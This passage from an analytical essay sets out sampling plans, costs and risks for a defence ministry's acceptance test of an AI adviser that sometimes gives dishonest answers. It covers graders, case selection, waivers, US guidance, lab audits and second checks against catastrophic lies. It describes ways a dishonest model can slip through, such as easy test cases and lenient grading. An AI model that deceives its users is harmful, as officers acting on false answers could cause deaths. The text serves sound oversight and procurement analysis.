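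The extra cases do protect the ministry if it needs an adviser and will keep testing candidates until one passes. Under the 76-case plan, it would test 2.5 candidates on average, and the one it bought would have a 5% chance of being a 3% model. Under the 390-case plan, it would test 1.3 on average, and that chance would fall to 2.5%. Bad candidates pass equally often under both plans, but the shorter test rejects more good ones, so the ministry has to test more candidates and has more chances to accept a bad one.

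Some real candidates will fall between 1% and 3%. Operators who expect many candidates at about 2% and think that is too high have some reason to prefer the short test, which passes fewer than half as many of those candidates as the longer test does.

With these losses, though, both plans are much too small. A test of 1,000 cases with 17 dishonest responses allowed has a producer's risk of about 1.4% and a consumer's risk of about 0.7%. It costs $122,000 more than the 390-case test but saves over $1 million. The 10% consumer's risk that the ministry took from convention is too high for this purchase.

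The calculation may still leave out people outside the contract. Suppose a wrong acceptance causes them another $200 million in harm that appears in no budget. Their expected loss is about $4 million per candidate under either of the smaller plans, which is more than the total in either column. Under the 1,000-case plan, it is about $0.3 million. An office that counts only its own costs would have no reason to consider this difference when choosing a plan.

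### Who should pay for the extra cases

The vendor is the obvious party to pay for the longer, 390-case test, because it loses most from a wrong rejection. If $3 million of the $5 million loss is the vendor's lost profit and $2 million is the force's loss from not having the tool, the test saves vendors an average of $1.2 million per candidate and the force $0.8 million. A vendor that knows its model is at 3% gains nothing from the longer test, so an offer to pay for it is also evidence of a good model, though weak evidence, because such a vendor might still spend $62,800 to look confident.

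There are better reasons for the ministry to pay. Its own side saves $0.8 million, more than 12 times the cost. A vendor would probably add the fee to its price anyway, and a small company might not be able to afford several such tests. Most importantly, whoever pays the graders tends to gain some influence over their work. If the ministry wants vendors to contribute, it can charge every bidder the same fee in advance and hire the graders itself.

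A test that fails too many good models can also drive vendors away. Suppose that preparing a bid, including security clearances and a secure installation, costs $1.5 million, and that winning brings in $3 million before that cost. A vendor with a 1% model would expect to bring in $1.4 million under the 76-case test and $2.9 million under the 390-case test, so it would bid only if the ministry used the longer one. If the ministry used the shorter test, a vendor that had measured its 1% model carefully would stay away, but one that wrongly believed its model never lied would still bid.

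If half the good vendors withdrew for this reason, bad models would make up about 9.6% of those accepted under the short test, compared with 5% if all vendors bid. With the longer test and all vendors bidding, it would be 2.5%. The consumer's risk stated in the contract would be 10% in all three cases.

A warranty can move some of the loss from a wrong acceptance back to the vendor. Suppose the vendor must repay the ministry's $50 million if its model's rate later turns out to be 3%. A vendor that knows its model is that bad has a 10% chance of passing, so submitting it would bring an average profit of $0.3 million, while the warranty would cost $5 million on average. Even if the ministry discovered only one bad model in ten, the average warranty cost would be $0.5 million, still more than the profit. But the ministry would have to measure the rate in use to enforce the warranty, and repayment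 wouldn't undo the harm to anyone who acted on a false answer.

### Four roles in the test

The contract sets the two nominal risks, but the actual risks also depend on who chooses the plan, supplies the cases, grades the responses and signs the acceptance. The table shows how one change by each of these people affects the 10% consumer's risk of the 390-case plan.

| Role | Change | Chance that a 3% model gets through |
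|---|---|---|
| Choosing the plan | Allow ten dishonest responses instead of seven | 38% |
| Supplying the cases | Fill half the test with requests on which the adviser never lies | 77% |
| Grading | Miss four lies in ten | 60% |
| Signing | Waive one failure in five | 28% |

Only the first change appears in the contract. The others can happen without anyone meaning to favour the vendor, for example when a busy tester reuses easy questions, a grader gives the adviser the benefit of the doubt, or a commander needs the system by spring. If the second and third happen together, a 3% model measures as 0.9% on the test and passes 97% of the time.

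The same people can shift losses to the vendor. A strict grader can fail most good models, as shown in the section on grading, and a tester who oversamples difficult requests without reweighting has a similar effect. A vendor that sees only the final count can't tell whether its model was at fault.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sensibly divides the work of supplying test cases. Developers and testers share one test dataset. A second, independent dataset must represent operations, share no items with the other datasets, and be withheld from the developers. The program manager, who runs the purchase, and the test organisations together appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the data. For systems on an oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve any departure from these procedures, which provides a check on the person who signs.

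The ministry could copy this and add two rules. A second grader, paid by neither the vendor nor the program manager, should regrade a random sample of the responses, including ones the first grader passed. The ministry should also publish both the consumer's risk and the number of failures it has waived, because waivers raise a nominal 10% risk above 10%.

Classifying a system by its importance can also shift the risk before any test begins. Courtney proposes three levels of certification for US military AI. Chatbots and document summarisers would get an automated check within 72 hours, intelligence and logistics aids would get a 15-day review, and safety-critical systems such as targeting would go through the full process. The ministry's adviser is a chatbot, but it may answer questions about where the enemy is. A program manager in a hurry could place it in the first level, which would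 give the officers who rely on it much less protection.

### What US documents require

US guidance would give a ministry little help in setting its quality levels and risks. The Department of Defense's manual is the strictest of the documents, but it excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, so it wouldn't cover the adviser. For the systems it does cover, it requires "robust statistical analysis" and calls for testers to define when a test is adequate, for example by how closely the data match the operational environment. It doesn't set two quality levels or two error risks, and it refers testers to other department issuances for general procedures and further metrics. A test with representative data could therefore satisfy the manual without anyone stating the chance of a wrong acceptance.

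The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises on testing during development, and also leaves generative AI to later releases. Its executive summary warns that AI models are unpredictable and change quickly, which makes it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests to acquisition decisions. It says test teams should help ensure that requirements are testable. Specifying two quality levels and two risks would be a natural way to do that, but the summary and introduction don't call for it.

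Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025) describe the closest match to the ministry's problem in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*. One of their three cases is an agency buying drones to search disaster sites. The agency knows nothing about the language model in the drones and gets one acceptance test before committing to a large purchase. They list calibration and deceptive content among the things to test, but give no quality levels or error risks. They identify the lack of a standard measure of test adequacy as a problem for the whole field.

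They also say that for most qualities one test instance may be enough to uncover a problem, while unfairness may take several to establish. That is true when the aim is to find a fault, but an acceptance test for honesty has the same difficulty as a test for fairness, because one lie in 390 responses is more likely if the model lies 1% of the time than if it lies 3% of the time.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit invited companies to build a common testing system and a set of benchmarks, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) quotes the call, which seeks a way to assess any vendor's system against "government-defined criteria", with methods for scoring, setting baselines and resisting gaming. Jamison (2026), in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, adds that the benchmarks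 must distinguish levels of performance and take their baselines from open models.

A sampling plan distinguishes between quality levels and specifies the probability of getting that distinction wrong, but neither account of the call mentions the probability. A baseline from an open model isn't a rejectable quality level (RQL). If the open model lies in 6% of its answers, an adviser that lies in 3% beats it comfortably, whether or not the buyer could accept 3%. Since the government wants to use the system across many programmes, each purchasing office would presumably have to set its own levels and risks.

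NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also known as NIST AI 200-2, leaves even more choices to the user. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The abstract mentions no quality levels or error risks. A ministry could add both when it states its objectives, but it wouldn't learn from the abstract that it needs them.

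A benchmark only produces a score, and someone still has to decide which scores pass and how often that decision may be wrong. Some critics think the main gap is a shortage of suitable tests, and more benchmarks would help with the choice of questions. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says the Defense Department lacks standardised, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that only about 2% of benchmarks relate to defence.

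According to Courtney, each US service currently sets its own sample sizes and its own threshold for sufficient evidence, and one service's certification of a model has no special standing with another. This duplicates work and gives bad models more chances to be accepted. If a vendor offers a 3% model to three services, each of which independently holds its consumer's risk to 10%, at least one of them will buy it 27% of the time. A law passed in December 2025 requires a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. Courtney expects the framework by June 2027, and it would be a good place to require the four numbers.

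### Audits under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the other three layers. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

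These audits would not replace the ministry's test, because finding that a company monitors its models well does not show how often one model is dishonest when given the ministry's documents and system prompt. The White House's December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the auditor the broader job of monitoring "model safety", but the published commitments include no defect rate or error risk. The vendor also hires its own auditor.

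Audits could still be useful to a buyer, much like the process controls that MIL-STD-1916 encourages. An auditor with access to a company's records could confirm how many versions it tested privately before submitting one, or whether an update involved no new training. A good report could also change the ministry's estimate of how many candidates are bad. If it lowered the estimate from a fifth to a tenth, the chance that a model accepted under the 390-case plan was bad would fall from 2.5% to 1.1%. The ministry should wait to see what the auditors examine before relying on a report in this way.

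### Whether to accept any error rate

Some lies could be catastrophic, such as a false assurance before a strike that a building is empty. A critic might say that no ministry should agree to a 10% chance of buying a model that tells such lies, and that a ministry that signs a contract with such a number in it accepts deaths as a normal part of procurement.

The usual reply is that every finite test has an error rate, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a test sometimes accepts a model that tells such lies in 1% of its responses. Any results that led it to accept this model could also come from a model that tells them in 3%, though less often. A rule that never accepts the 3% model can therefore never accept the 1% model, and the ministry could reject both without paying for a test.

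The problem remains even if the ministry demands a perfect score. If it allows no catastrophic lies in 390 test cases, a model that tells one in every thousand responses will pass 68% of the time. At a thousand answers a day, officers would then get about one such lie a day. A ministry that announced "zero tolerance" and ran this test would have accepted that risk without disclosing it, so the people exposed to it couldn't object.

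The reply is correct, but it only shows that the ministry should state its test's error rate, not that such a test is enough protection. The critic is also right about what the contract should allow. The chance that a test passes a bad model is separate from the number of lies the vendor may deliver, and that number can be zero, as it was under MIL-STD-105. The ministry can forbid every catastrophic lie, hold the vendor liable for each one, and still publish the chance that its test will pass a model that tells such lies.

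Cost also limits testing. Ruling out a rate of one catastrophic lie in 100,000 responses with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 test cases with no such lie. At $200 each, they would cost about $60 million, more than the assumed loss from a wrong acceptance. If the loss is really a war or a massacre, $60 million may be cheap, but the ministry would still have trouble finding that many realistic and independent cases.

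A second safeguard can reach the same rate for much less money. About 3,000 clean cases, costing $600,000, would rule out a rate of catastrophic lies above one in 1,000. If a separate check, such as a fresh look at the original surveillance, then caught at least 99% of those lies, fewer than one response in 100,000 would be a catastrophic lie that the check missed. To show that the check catches 99%, the ministry could plant 299 false assurances and require it to catch them all, for another $60,000. Each result would have 95% confidence, so both would hold with at least 90% confidence.

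The 99% figure is the weakest part of this argument. Planted lies may be easier to catch than the model's own, and a lie good enough to fool an officer may also fool the checker, especially if the checker is a similar model or reads the same faulty report. The failure rates of the two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If the ministry can't arrange that, it should not authorise a strike on the basis of the adviser's answer, however well the adviser did in the test.
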